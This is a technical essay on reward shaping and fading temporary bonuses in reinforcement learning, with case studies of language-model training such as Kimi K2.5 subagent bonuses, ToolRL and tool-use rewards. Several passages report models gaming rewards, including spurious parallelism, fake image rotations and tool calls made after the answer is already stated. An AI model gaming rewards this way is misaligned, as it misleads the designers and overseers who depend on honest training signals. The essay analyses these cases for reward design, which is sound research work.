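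In group-relative training, the shaping term has no effect at all if the program scores each answer as a whole, without discounting, and the final potential is zero. All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping adds the same constant, $-w\Phi(s_0)$, to every score, and subtracting the group mean removes it. If the final potential is not zero, the term acts as an ordinary bonus for certain final answers, which the theorem does not cover.

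### Shaping as a first guess

The theorem concerns the best policies, not how quickly an agent finds one. For a simple class of learners, though, it is possible to state exactly what potential-based shaping does. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, and after each step it moves one entry by a fraction $\alpha$ of an error:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

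Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, compares two such learners. One starts with zeros in its table and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward, but its table starts with $\Phi(s)$ in every entry for state $s$. If their first step goes from a state with potential 5 to one with potential 6, with no task reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaped learner's error is the shaping reward, $0.9 \times 6 - 5 = 0.4$. The other learner's estimates are 5 for the old state and 6 for the new one, so its error is also 0.4. Wiewiora proves by induction that, given the same experience, both tables always change by the same amounts and differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$.

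The two learners also behave identically if their choice of action depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state. This is true if they always take the highest-valued action, if they do so with occasional random moves, or if they use the usual softmax rule. For problems with a table of states, Wiewiora therefore recommends setting the table's initial estimates instead of changing the reward. He left open whether the result holds for continuous states, and his proof doesn't extend to neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state changes it for others.

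So a potential can slow learning for the same reasons as poor initial value estimates. Wiewiora notes that if the estimates start too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to reach a goal even once. Polynomial time is enough if they start too high and the environment is deterministic.

Even with a perfect potential, the speed of learning can depend on the agent's initial value estimates. If $\Phi(s)$ equals the best achievable return from each state, the best actions have a shaped value of exactly zero and all the others are negative. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found this dependence when they tested such a potential on a 25-by-25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. With initial estimates of zero, an untried action looks as good as the best one, so the agent can't tell them apart until it has tried both.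 With estimates slightly below zero, the best action's estimate rises above the rest the first time the agent tries it. According to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko also found that adding a constant to the potential improved learning with neural networks, although the constant makes no difference in the idealised theory.

### Potentials that change

In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change while the agent is acting. Their shaping term is

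$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

where $k$ here advances with every step the agent takes. The agent leaves $s$ under one version of the potential and arrives in $s'$ under the next. It then leaves $s'$ under the version that applied when it arrived, so the terms still cancel in pairs, and the total is $-\Phi_0(s_0)$ if the final potential is zero. In a task that never ends, the potentials must instead stay within a common bound.

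The cancellation holds whatever changes the potential, be it a timetable, a human trainer or the agent's own value estimates. But the state must again include whatever the reward rule depends on. Bahrpeyma argues that if the potential depends on the learner's estimates, the guarantee applies to a much larger problem whose state includes the learner itself, and this does not imply that the best policies of the original task are preserved.

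In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential from arbitrary advice during training, so that any bonus could be added under the theorem's guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Behboudian and colleagues later showed, by proof and by experiment, that the method can change the best policy. Their replacement leaves the reward alone and uses the advice to influence the choice of actions, with an influence that fades over time.

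### What a falling weight leaves behind

A designer who wants to fade out a potential-based bonus will probably keep the potential fixed and multiply the whole term by a falling weight. If $w_t$ is the weight in force at step $t$ of an episode, the agent receives $w_t[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)]$. Each intermediate state's potential now enters the sum with the weight $w_{t-1}$ when the agent arrives and $-w_t$ when it leaves. With a final potential of zero, the total is

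$$-w_0\Phi(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \gamma^t\,(w_{t-1} - w_t)\,\Phi(s_t)$$

The sum on the right depends on what the agent does. While the weight falls, the agent gets extra reward for being in states with a high potential. For the terms to cancel fully, the program has to take each weight from the same time step as its state, as Devlin and Kudenko do with the potentials, and use $\gamma w_{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - w_t\Phi(s_t)$.

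In the robot example, the potential equals the metres gained and $\gamma = 0.999$. One policy walks straight to the door and arrives at step 200. The other walks nine metres, waits there until step 400 and finishes the walk at step 420. The table gives their returns, including shaping, when the weight is 1 at the start of the episode.

| Weight during the episode | Direct walk | Waiting at nine metres |
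|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Falls by one millionth per step | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Drops from 1 to 0 at step 400 | 0.82 | 6.69 |
| Same drop, with paired weights | 0.82 | 0.66 |

In the slow decline, the remainder adds 0.001 to the direct walk and 0.002 to the other, far too little to change their ranking. In the sudden drop, the waiting robot collects nine points and keeps them, because the weight is zero by the time it reaches the door. Those points are worth 6.03 when discounted to the start of the episode. With paired weights, the robot loses the nine points at the moment of the drop.

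The total over the whole run is similar whether the weight falls gradually or suddenly. A robot that stood at nine metres while the weight fell from 1 to 0 over a million steps would collect about nine points before discounting, spread over 1,250 episodes of 800 steps. With a sudden drop, it would collect them all in a single episode. The agent can hardly learn to wait for a drop that happens once, but if thousands of simulated robots are mid-episode when it happens, the next update will reinforce whatever the robots with the highest potentials were doing.

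The simplest remedy is to change the weight only between episodes. Then $w_{t-1} = w_t$ throughout each episode, every term of the remainder is zero, and shaping again adds only a constant. Bahrpeyma writes that a time-varying weight on a fixed potential does not preserve the best policies, and that the weight must go inside the potential. That is right for tasks without episodes and for weights that change during an episode, but it is unnecessary when the weight changes only between episodes. Language model training usually meets this condition already, because each answer is an episode and the weight changes only from one update to the next. With parallel simulators, each one needs to keep its weight fixed until its own episode ends.

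### A case from chip design

*PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026) uses a falling weight of this kind to train agents that place decoupling capacitors, which steady a chip's power supply. On the larger of two grids, 25 by 25, the agent places 101 capacitors one at a time, and a simulator scores the layout only after the last one. The potential is higher when capacitors are close to the point where the simulator measures impedance, and lower when they crowd together. The weight on the shaping term falls from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve over 200 epochs of 1,000 samples each.

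Yang does not state whether the weight can change within an episode, but this hardly matters here because the weight never falls by more than 0.008 in an epoch. A larger problem is that Yang does not set the potential of the finished layout to zero. Without discounting, the shaping rewards in an episode add up to $w[\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)]$. Early in training, the agent therefore earns a bonus at nearly full weight for finishing with a high-potential layout, even if that layout performs poorly in the simulator.

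PhysEDA includes a proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof compares only episodes that end in the same layout. In this task, the simulator's reward depends only on the final layout, so those episodes already received equal rewards before shaping. The proof does not rule out that shaping gives a worse layout the highest total reward. The schedule restores the original objective when the shaping weight reaches zero.

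On the larger grid, shaping improved the task score, which excludes the bonus and is better when lower, from −15.70 to −17.40 with one network architecture and from −10.53 to −13.34 with another. But Yang reports only one random seed and no run with a constant weight on this task, so the gain can't be credited to the schedule. It is also unclear whether the gain comes from anything the theorem covers. If Yang had set the final potential to zero, shaping would have changed only the noise in the updates of REINFORCE, the learning algorithm used here, and not their average. The improvement may well come from the bonus for plausible layouts, which is sensible to add but isn't neutral.

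### Bonuses without a potential

Most of the bonuses and penalties in the earlier examples are not potential-based, so at a fixed weight they can change which policy is best. Once the weight is exactly zero, the training reward is the task reward, so the best policies are the original ones.

The best policies are usually right some time before that. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, there is a gap between the return of the best policies and that of the next best. Shaping can add or subtract at most $wF_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $F_{\max}$ is its largest size at any step, so it cannot reverse the order once twice this amount is smaller than the gap. In the earlier pacing example, the direct walk has the highest return once the weight is below about 0.05. (The learner may still respond to far smaller weights, as group-relative training does when every attempt fails.)

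Designers can also repair some bonuses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies of a given task, a larger class than potential-based terms. Bahrpeyma's review includes generalized reward matching, which Forbes and colleagues proposed in 2024 for novelty bonuses. The agent receives its bonus as usual, and the program subtracts it later in the same episode, scaled up to compensate for discounting, so that the two cancel out by the end. Without this correction, agents in small grid worlds settled on worse policies.

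All of these guarantees concern the best policies under a given reward. When the bonus's weight reaches zero, the agent still has the policy it learned under the old reward, which may not be good at the task. If the agent never reaches the door, the task reward provides no signal for changing that policy, so behavior learned from the bonus can persist after the bonus is gone.

### Outdated value estimates

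Even a potential-based term whose weight changes only between episodes can disturb the learner. Under Wiewiora's equivalence, a Q-learner with shaping weight $w$ and table $Q$ behaves like an unshaped learner with the table $Q + w\Phi$. If the weight falls to $w'$ while the table stays the same, the equivalent unshaped table becomes $Q + w'\Phi$. Lowering the weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting $(w - w')\Phi(s)$ from every action value an unshaped learner has learned in state $s$. Q-learning can recover, because it converges from any starting table given enough exploration and a suitably shrinking learning rate, but the convergence proof gives no useful bound on how long that takes.

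Adding $(w - w')\Phi(s)$ to every estimate for state $s$ whenever the weight changes from $w$ to $w'$ corrects the estimates exactly. The learner then continues as if the weight had never changed. So annealing a potential-based term has no benefit of its own for a tabular learner of this kind, because it either spoils the estimates or, with the correction, has no effect.

PPO's second network, the critic, supplies its baseline by estimating the return from each state. Suppose the critic is accurate at weight $w$ when the weight falls to $w'$. A one-step estimate of an action's advantage, the reward plus the discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one, is then off by

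$$-(w - w')\,F(s, s')$$

The critic's estimates still include a shaping reward that the agent no longer receives. If the robot's weight drops from 1 to 0, each metre towards the door looks about one point worse than it is, and each metre back looks one point better. Until the critic adjusts to the new reward, the updates push the robot away from the door. Smaller changes in weight cause smaller errors, which is a reason to lower weights slowly, separate from any effect on the best policy. Comparing the critic's estimates with complete returns avoids the push, because the error is then the same for every action in a state. PPO usually mixes the two kinds of estimate, which weakens the push but doesn't remove it.

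These formulas follow from the definitions, but how much the disturbance matters for a large network is an empirical question that none of the theorems about changing potentials covers. Using the critic as the potential adds a feedback loop, because the shaping reward then depends on the estimates it helps to train. In 2025, Adamczyk and colleagues, whose work Bahrpeyma reviews, proved that such a method converges when values are stored in a table. They also measured faster training on Atari games with neural networks.

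### Stored transitions

Many algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If the buffer stores only the total reward, each stored reward keeps the shaping weight that applied when the step was collected. Suppose the buffer holds the last million steps and the weight drops abruptly from 1 to 0. Half a million steps later, half of the buffer still has the old weight, so on average the learner is training on $R + 0.5F$. If the weight instead declines linearly over ten million steps, the average weight in the buffer is only 0.05 when the current weight reaches zero.

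Storing $R$ and $F$ separately solves this, since the program can then compute $R + w_kF$ with the current weight each time it draws a step. A potential that itself changes needs more care. According to Bahrpeyma, recomputing both states' potentials under the current version gives a valid fixed-potential term for that moment, but the learner then faces a series of slightly different problems. Recomputing only the arrival state's potential destroys the cancellation. Storing the original potentials preserves the reward as it was at collection but mixes many versions of the potential in one batch. He found no controlled experiment comparing these options.

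PPO and GRPO largely avoid this problem because they normally discard their data after a few updates, but their target still changes whenever the weight does.

### Reward normalisation

Training programs often divide the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep updates at a steady size. When they do this to the combined reward, the learner does not see the schedule the designer wrote. Suppose the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, the shaping term has one of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. After normalisation, the standard deviation of the shaping part is

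$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{0.01 + w^2}}$$

which is 0.995 at a weight of 1, 0.98 at 0.5 and still 0.71 at 0.1. Only at a weight of 0.01 does it fall to 0.10. The designer has removed nine tenths of the bonus before the learner sees a third of it go. Meanwhile, the task reward grows tenfold in normalised terms, mostly towards the end. A running estimate also lags behind, so after a sudden drop the program goes on dividing a small reward by a large number.

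Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task reward and the shaping reward separately, and normalising them separately where their relative size matters. This is practical advice that no theorem requires. Dividing the whole reward by a fixed positive number never changes the best policy.

### Early experience that is hard to undo

Learning from an earlier reward may also make a neural network less able to learn from a later one. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin et al., 2022) describes one form of this, in which agents overfitted to their first experiences and then made poor use of better data that came later. Periodically resetting part of the network while keeping the replay buffer improved performance on several benchmarks. Loss of plasticity is a broader effect, in which a network trained for a long time on changing targets becomes worse at learning anything new. *Loss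 of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) reports that networks trained with standard methods on long sequences of tasks eventually learned no better than a shallow network.

Both papers measured these effects, though neither was designed to test reward schedules. An early bonus plausibly makes the effects worse, because the agent's first experiences are then mostly of seeking the bonus, and each change in the bonus's weight changes the learning target. But an agent that fails to improve after its bonus is gone may have a trainable network but never sample the better behaviour. Resetting the network would help a robot whose buffer already contains some direct walks to the door, but not one that has only ever paced, because its buffer contains nothing better to learn from.

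## Fading out early bonuses

Some behaviours help with a task only after practice, and an agent that gets no reward for its first clumsy attempts will not practise. A designer can reward such a behaviour with a bonus until it starts to help with the task, and then remove the bonus.

Suppose a language model answers 30 per cent of a set of research questions correctly when it works alone. When it delegates parts of a question to helpers, it gets only 20 per cent right at first, because it divides the work badly, though with practice it could reach 50 per cent. The task reward pushes it to work alone, so it never gets the practice. A bonus of $w$ for delegating raises the average score of delegation to $0.20 + w$, so delegation wins if $w$ is above 0.10. At any point in training, the bonus is large enough if

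$$w > p_{\text{alone}} - p_{\text{delegate}}$$

where the two $p$'s are the current success rates. If practice adds one percentage point every 100 updates, the required bonus shrinks to zero at update 1,000. A linear fade from 0.15 to zero over 1,000 updates stays above the requirement all the way. If the designer fades the same bonus over 500 updates, it falls short at update 250, when delegation succeeds 22.5 per cent of the time. From then on, training favours working alone again, and the practice stops.

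Keeping the bonus for ever has a cost too. With $w = 0.15$, the model will delegate a question that it would get right 60 per cent of the time alone and only 50 per cent of the time with helpers. (This arithmetic uses average scores. In group-relative training, even a tiny bonus pushes at full strength when every attempt fails.)

In an early example, *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal et al., 2017) trained pairs of simulated bodies to compete in wrestling and other contact games. The task reward $R$ came at the end of a bout and depended on who won. Because an untrained body can barely stand, the agents also received a reward $s$ at every step for basic movement skills. The training reward was $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)R$, with $\alpha$ falling linearly from 1 to 0, so the reward for winning faded in as the reward for movement faded out.

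### Paying a model to delegate

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a large language model that learned to delegate in roughly this way. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, can answer a question itself or start subagents, more copies that work on parts of the question at the same time. Training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their results as observations, like the output of any other tool. The Kimi Team chose this design because whether the final answer is right does not show which subagents did good work.

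Left to the task reward, the orchestrator tends to do everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. The Kimi Team therefore added a reward for starting subagents. This invited a shortcut called spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way. A second added reward, for the rate at which subagents finish their subtasks, is meant to counter it. In the notation used here, the training reward is

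$$R' = R + w_1 F_{\text{start}} + w_2 F_{\text{finish}}$$

and both weights decline to zero during training. Kimi's launch announcement calls this staged reward shaping.

The second term closes only part of the loophole. An orchestrator that starts twenty subagents and gives them impossible jobs scores poorly on $F_{\text{finish}}$, but if it asks them all to look up the same date, they can all finish and it collects both bonuses for redundant work. Only the task reward measures whether the subtasks contributed to the answer, which is a good reason to lower both bonus weights to zero and not just the first.

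The Kimi Team also changed how it counts the time an attempt takes. An attempt runs in stages, and its length in what the report calls critical steps is

$$(m_1 + n_1) + (m_2 + n_2) + \dots + (m_T + n_T)$$

where $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ and $n_t$ is the number taken by the slowest subagent in that stage. Suppose the orchestrator spends one step starting three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 15 steps. The stage counts as 16 steps, while a single agent doing the same work would need 37. Under a limit of 20, only the parallel attempt can finish. Ten more useless subagents that take two steps each would leave the count at 16, so this measure gives no reason to add them but does not penalise them either.

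Many of the training questions also suit parallel work. The Kimi Team wrote prompts that require wide searches or several separate lines of reasoning, which a single agent would struggle to complete within its limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts contain no instructions to delegate, but delegating makes the model more likely to earn the task reward, even after the bonuses have gone.

That makes it hard to judge how much the bonuses contributed. The report's training chart shows accuracy and the amount of parallel work rising together, as one would expect if the bonuses had started a useful habit. But the step limit and the choice of questions might have produced the same curves without the bonuses, either more slowly or just as fast. A run with the same limit and questions but no bonuses would settle this, but neither the announcement nor the report's account of the reward includes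 one. They also omit the starting weights, the length and shape of the decline, the exact formula for $F_{\text{start}}$, and any ablation (a run that removes one part of the method to see what it contributed).

The published results compare the finished system with a single agent. On wide searches, the swarm raised a combined score for the accuracy and completeness of the items found from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent, and it cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. Delegation was therefore worth learning, but this comparison does not show whether the schedule taught it. Zhang (2026) surveys the field up to 4 May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. He calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but treats the company's swarm-size figures as reported and not independently reproduced.

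### Abrupt and gradual shifts

Smaller experiments do compare schedules. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train language models to call software tools, such as a function that books a cinema ticket. The model earns a format reward of 0 or 1 for laying out its reply correctly, and a correctness reward between −3 and 3 for choosing the right tools and filling in the right values. Format is much easier to learn, and most of the gain in the format reward came in the first 30 updates of a run of just over 100.

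Qian and colleagues put more emphasis on format early and more on correctness later. The abrupt version changed the balance at update 30, while the gradual version changed it a little at every update. They also tested a constant reward in which correctness ranged only from −1 to 1. Multiplying both rewards by the same number has no effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the table gives the ratio between the two rewards' ranges, calculated from the published formulas. It also gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

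| | Constant | Constant, narrower correctness range | Abrupt switch | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format range : correctness range | 1:6 | 1:2 | 1:2, then 1:12 | 1:1 falling to 1:3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.2 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 53.0 | 51.8 | 50.7 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

The gradual shift scored 3 to 7 points higher than the abrupt switch on all three models. Qian and colleagues conclude that sudden changes in the reward can harm learning. Compared with the ordinary constant reward, though, the gradual shift scored half a point lower on the smallest model and 0.8 and 2.8 points higher on the other two. The results table gives one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so these smaller differences may be noise.

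The two schedules also differ in more than the speed of the shift. For its first 30 updates, the abrupt run used the same reward as the constant run with the narrower correctness range, and it finished only about one point below that run on each model. Most of its deficit against the ordinary constant reward therefore appeared without any switch. But if emphasis on format caused the deficit, the gradual run should have done even worse, because the published formulas gave format more relative weight than the ordinary constant reward did throughout training. Neither the abrupt switch nor the emphasis on format explains all four columns. A cleaner test would move both schedules from the same starting ratio to the same final ratio.

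The smallest model lost much of its ability to hold back when none of the available tools fitted the request. Its accuracy on that skill was 56 per cent with the constant reward, 16 per cent with the narrower range and 11 per cent after the abrupt switch. It still called tools as accurately after the abrupt switch as under the constant reward, scoring 78 per cent on one basic test in both cases.

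An outdated critic can't explain these results, because GRPO has no critic. The format reward also stays throughout these runs, as it should, because a program has to read the model's tool calls. ToolRL therefore tests shifting the balance between two permanent rewards, which is only indirect evidence about removing a temporary one.

In the same experiments, Qian and colleagues rewarded the model for longer reasoning, up to a target length, and accuracy on the smallest model fell from 46.2 to 33.2. When they doubled the target gradually during training, accuracy fell further, to 28.5. The rising target also did slightly worse than the fixed one on the two larger models. They did not try fading this bonus out, but it had not taught a useful habit that fading could preserve.

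### Partial credit before full credit

A temporary reward can also be a more generous version of the task reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied programming problems that a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never solved in 128 attempts. The problems came from Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues rewrote the game in a new programming language so that the model could not have seen solutions during its earlier training. In the main family of problems, the program must accept a robot if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours.

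The task reward was 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 for anything else. The model learned nothing from this reward alone because every attempt in every group scored 0. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed. This reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 updates, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

Partial credit can stall training when near misses outnumber full solutions. Suppose that, in a group of sixteen programs, one passes every test, seven pass 90 per cent of the tests and eight pass half. With partial credit, the full solution has an advantage of +1.42 and each near miss has +0.93, but there are seven near misses, so the update mostly reinforces them. With the all-or-nothing reward, the solution has +3.87 and every other program has −0.26. Near misses can be easy to produce in these puzzles,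 because a program that accepts every robot passes every test in which the robot should be accepted, without reading the tape.

Sun and colleagues therefore used partial credit only as a warm-up and switched to the all-or-nothing reward afterwards. For about 450 updates after the switch, fewer than 1 per cent of programs passed every test. Then the success rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. The trained model also solved all 100 problems held out from training when allowed enough attempts, while the original model had solved none of them.

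The long flat stretch makes it easy to misjudge such a schedule. A designer who stopped the run 300 updates after the switch would have concluded that removing the partial credit had failed. Each update used 48 problems and 16 programs for each, or 768 programs in all. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a full solution turns up about once every 13 updates. Each one is strongly reinforced, which makes the next more likely. A success rate can compound this way for a long time before the increase shows on a chart.

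However, the warm-up has to produce some full solutions. On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the partial score rose modestly and levelled off while the share of full solutions stayed at zero. Switching rewards at that point would have left the model with no reward signal. Sun and colleagues conclude that whether the method works depends on the model's ability and the difficulty of the problems.

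Another experiment used easier problems instead of partial credit to prepare the model for the main family. The model first practised on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. It mastered the main problems after practising on a family that involved matching colour patterns, but not after one that involved reading the colours as binary numbers. Partial credit avoids the need to find a suitable intermediate family.

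On a family of problems that the model could already solve occasionally, a warm-up of 100 updates with partial credit led to faster and steadier progress than using the all-or-nothing reward from the start, which brought slow improvement and sometimes setbacks. So the warm-up can be worthwhile even when the task reward already gives a little signal. On another set of problems, simulations of bouncing balls, the model had some successes from the start and trained without a warm-up. Its success rate still jumped suddenly to about 70 per cent near update 200, so changing the reward did not cause the jump.

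The rewards switched all at once, and the model still reached nearly perfect scores, so an abrupt change need not ruin a run. This doesn't directly contradict ToolRL, because Sun and colleagues did not test a gradual fade, which might have shortened the flat stretch.

### Does the behaviour outlast the bonus?

In Manufactoria, the designer has no interest in near misses once full solutions appear. A bonus for using tools or starting subagents is different, because the designer may hope that the behaviour continues. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, using a method called ToolsRL (separate from ToolRL). They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images with tools for zooming, rotating, flipping and drawing. For the first 200 updates, they rewarded the model only for using the tools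 well and for its output format. For the next 200, they replaced the tool reward with a reward for correct answers and kept the format reward.

Throughout the 200 second-stage updates that Dong and colleagues measured, the model kept making about three to five tool calls per question, while a model rewarded only for correct answers stayed near one. On rotated or flipped documents, the two-stage model scored 77.3, compared with 62.6 for the model rewarded only for answers. Combining the tool and answer rewards in a single stage gave a score of 58.1, and the model often reverted to reasoning in text.

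Part of the gain may come from extra training, since the first stage added 200 updates and used labels for where to zoom or which way to turn the image. The benefit also depended on the task. On a test of questions about tables, the two-stage model scored 70.2 and the model trained on answers alone scored 70.6.

Unlike Kimi's reward for starting subagents, the tool reward measured how well the model used the tool. For zooming, the score depended on how much of the relevant region the crop contained. Half of the reward was based on the best tool result anywhere in the attempt, and half on the result the model named as the right one. When Dong and colleagues used only the first half, the model made many redundant calls, because one good crop earned the full reward no matter how many useless crops the model also made. With only the second half, the model used tools sparingly and explored less.

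Even with this reward, the model learned a shortcut. When the first stage included documents that were already upright, it learned to name the original image as the correct one without rotating anything. Dong and colleagues removed the upright documents from that stage. Accuracy on the rotated test rose from 67.1 to 79.4 per cent, while tool calls fell from 7.0 to 4.3 per question, so more calls did not mean better tool use.

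A habit can also persist after its bonus ends without being useful. If a tool call makes no difference to the answer, attempts with and without it score the same on average, so the task reward neither encourages nor discourages the call. And if nearly every attempt uses tools, a group contains few tool-free attempts for comparison.

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, found a case in which tool use fell while accuracy rose. They took Mini-o3, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained to zoom in on parts of an image, and trained it for up to 100 updates on 1,200 questions about the spatial relations between objects in photographs. They then tested it on 5,250 other questions. The table shows the share of attempts that used the zoom tool at the end of training, and the test accuracy.

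| Training | Attempts using the tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Correct answers plus a tool bonus | 100% | 59.9% |
| No tool allowed | 0% | 58.1% |
| Correct answers plus a reward for varied output | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Varied output, no tool allowed | 0% | 57.8% |

In all the runs with the tool, tool use started at about 20 per cent. The bonus raised it to 100 per cent and increased accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 37 more correct answers out of 5,250. On a second test, of depth and distance, the model trained with the bonus scored 74.5 per cent, worse than both the model trained on answers alone (76.7) and the original Mini-o3 (77.6).

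The bonus made the model zoom more often but did not make it look at more of the image. Kim and colleagues sampled 50 attempts per question from a checkpoint of each run and measured how much the crops overlapped. With the bonus, the model made about three times as many crops, but the average overlap was almost the same (0.557 against 0.554) because it kept zooming in on the same conspicuous objects. The reward for varied output, which increased whenever the model's choice of words became too predictable, reduced the overlap to 0.494.

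Kim and colleagues interpret tools as scaffolding that helps the model while it learns and can then be removed. The strongest support comes from the two runs that rewarded varied output. The model that could zoom hardly did so by the end, yet it scored 5.1 points higher than the one that had never had the tool. Without the reward for variety, the gap was only 1.1 points. If this interpretation is right, a designer who wants accurate answers should not judge a faded bonus by whether the behaviour continues after the bonus is gone.

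The two projects gave their models different reasons to use tools. A rotated page is hard to read until someone turns it, so the task reward continues to encourage use of the rotation tool. A model can often judge which of two objects is closer from the whole photograph, so zooming adds steps for little gain. Kim and colleagues suspect that training favors shorter attempts, though tool use collapsed even with an algorithm designed to reduce that bias. The models' habits also differed. Dong and colleagues' model was already using tools routinely when its bonus ended, whereas Mini-o3 used none in four in five attempts at the spatial questions from the beginning.

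### Paying only for correct answers

The tool bonus that Kim and colleagues tested went only to attempts with a correct answer, a design they took from DeepEyes, an earlier visual agent. If $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $T$ is 1 for an attempt that uses a tool and 0 for one that does not, the training reward is

$$R' = R + wRT$$

The main alternative to fading out a tool-use bonus is to give it only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer always scores 0, however many tools the model used, so the model can't earn reward from the bonus while failing the task. The designer can keep the bonus's weight constant, which avoids the risk of choosing a bad schedule.

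For the same reason, the bonus does nothing while every attempt fails. In the earlier example of a model that solves 1 per cent of its problems, 92 per cent of groups contain no correct answer, and the bonus has no effect in those groups. It would have been useless at the start on the Manufactoria problems. An unconditional bonus or partial credit can still distinguish between failed attempts, so a bonus that depends on success cannot replace a temporary reward when every attempt fails.

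When success is possible but unlikely, a conditional bonus has to be larger than an unconditional one. The model in the delegation example got 20 per cent of questions right with helpers and 30 per cent alone. An unconditional bonus had to exceed 0.10, but a conditional bonus $w$ has to satisfy $0.20(1+w) > 0.30$, so it must exceed 0.5. If the designer leaves the bonus slightly above 0.5, the model will later delegate questions that it gets right 60 per cent of the time alone and only 40 per cent of the time with helpers. The designer may therefore want to fade out a conditional bonus as well, because it can make the model fail more often even though it rewards only success.

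The bonus can also dominate training once the model has mastered a problem. When every attempt at a question is right, only the bonus separates their scores, so it has its full effect however small $w$ is, just as a format bonus does when every attempt fails. On every question the model answers reliably, the bonus therefore trains it towards using the tool every time. This probably explains much of the rise to 100 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the tool hardly affected accuracy.

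Dong and colleagues compared the same kind of bonus with their two-stage method. On rotated documents, the bonus scored 71.1, compared with 62.6 for training on answers alone and 77.3 for the two-stage method. On one test of fine detail in high-resolution images, the bonus lowered the score from 92.2 to 84.3. They also noticed that the model often stated its answer before calling a tool. Such an attempt meets both conditions for the bonus, a correct answer and a tool call, even though the tool contributed nothing to the answer.

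## Holding back penalties during early exploration

An early penalty can stop an agent from practising, so designers often give penalties the opposite schedule to bonuses. They suspend the penalty at first, raise its weight gradually during a warm-up, or alternate between training with and without it.

### When a penalty becomes safe

If every attempt carries a penalty of $w$ and success gives a reward of 1, the agent breaks even at a success rate of $w$. A designer who wants a final penalty of 0.30 can introduce it in full once the agent succeeds more than 30 per cent of the time. Until then, the penalty has to stay below the current success rate. The numbers in this table are made up for illustration.

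| Update | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate if the agent keeps trying | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Warm-up from the first update | 0 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| Suspension until update 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The warm-up brings the penalty to full weight when the agent succeeds four times in five, but makes it too heavy near the start. If the weight and the success rate both change steadily between the columns, the weight exceeds the success rate from about update 290 to about update 1,330. Actual results could be worse, because an agent that tries less often also improves more slowly.

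Suspending the penalty avoids this, but the agent then practises for 3,000 updates with no reason to avoid the behaviour it will later be penalised for. A robot might learn to reach the door by throwing itself forward, and a later penalty for falls would then force it to learn walking almost from scratch. The relevant success rate is therefore the one the agent would have once it behaves as the penalty requires, which may be lower than its current rate.

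In group-relative training, even the small penalty at the start of a warm-up has its full effect on problems where every attempt fails, so only suspending the penalty entirely protects the agent on those problems.

For a language model with a length penalty, the equivalent of standing still is answering without thinking. Suppose a model can answer directly in 500 tokens or reason for 4,000, and the penalty is $w$ per thousand tokens. Reasoning scores higher on average if

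$$p_{\text{reason}} - p_{\text{direct}} > 3.5\,w$$

Early in training, reasoning might raise the success rate only from 10 to 12 per cent, in which case any $w$ above 0.006 favours the direct answer. If training later raises the success rate to 60 per cent with reasoning and 20 per cent without it, the limit rises to 0.11. The limit depends on how much the extra tokens help, so a high overall success rate isn't enough to make the penalty safe. The limit also differs between problems, so a penalty that suits the average problem can still discourage reasoning on the hard ones.

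### Legged robots

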